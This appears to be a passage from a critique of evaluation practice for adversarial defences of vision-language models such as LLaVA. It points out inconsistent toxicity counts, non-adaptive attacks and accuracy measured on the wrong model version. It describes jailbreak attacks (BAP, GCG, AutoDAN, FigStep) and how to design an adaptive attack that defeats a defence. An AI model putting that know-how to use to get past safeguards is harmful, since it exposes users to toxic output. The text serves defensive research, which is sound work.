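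A reported attack budget needs to be accompanied by the number of attack steps and some check on the labels. In both studies by Malik's group, a classifier counted toxic answers to about 1,200 prompts accompanied by an altered image. *Robust-LLaVA* reports 503 such answers for CLIP, 299 for FARE and 272 for ViT-H, all at 128/255. The 2026 paper reports the same three counts at 64/255 and attributes the 272 to AdvXLCLIP-L rather than ViT-H, so at least one set of labels must be wrong. In the later paper, the CLIP count also falls from 573 to 503 when the budget rises from 16/255 to 64/255. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so the attack at 64/255 can't have been close to the strongest possible.

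How well a defence works can depend heavily on whether the attacker knows about it. When Malik, Naseer and Khan computed attack images on LLaVA with plain CLIP and showed them to LLaVA with FARE, the COCO score was 117.4 at 4/255, as good as without an attack. Images computed on the FARE model lowered the score to 35.4. A test that used only the images computed on plain CLIP would therefore have wrongly suggested that FARE gave full protection.

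The same researchers also tested adding random noise to each image before passing it to plain CLIP. This raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of robust encoders. The defence still helped when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged the attack's loss over many noisy copies. But the researchers caution that it doesn't hold against a fully adaptive attacker with complete access, and they recommend it only as a practical measure where the attacker can't see what happens at inference.

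Lu and colleagues describe their final test as adaptive, with an attacker fully aware of ProEAT. On LLaVA, the success rate of BAP, which alters both image and text, fell from 68 to 2 per cent. The rates for the text attacks GCG and AutoDAN fell to 8 per cent, from 98 and 100 per cent respectively. All three attacks existed before the defence, and Lu and colleagues don't explain how they adapted them. Elsewhere they assume the attacker has only public interface access. Rerunning an attack on the defended model is better than reusing old images, but an adaptive attack should be designed to defeat the defence, for example by optimising through the new connector towards a picture target.

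Clean performance and attack success must be measured on the same version of the model. For Bunny, Lu and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 0.2 per cent and an accuracy of 54.7, which is 0.7 points below the undefended model. Their table of training stages shows that this accuracy was measured after one pass, when FigStep still worked 17 per cent of the time. Success rates were near zero after two and three passes, when accuracy was 52.7 and 51.3, so the protection lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 4.1 points.
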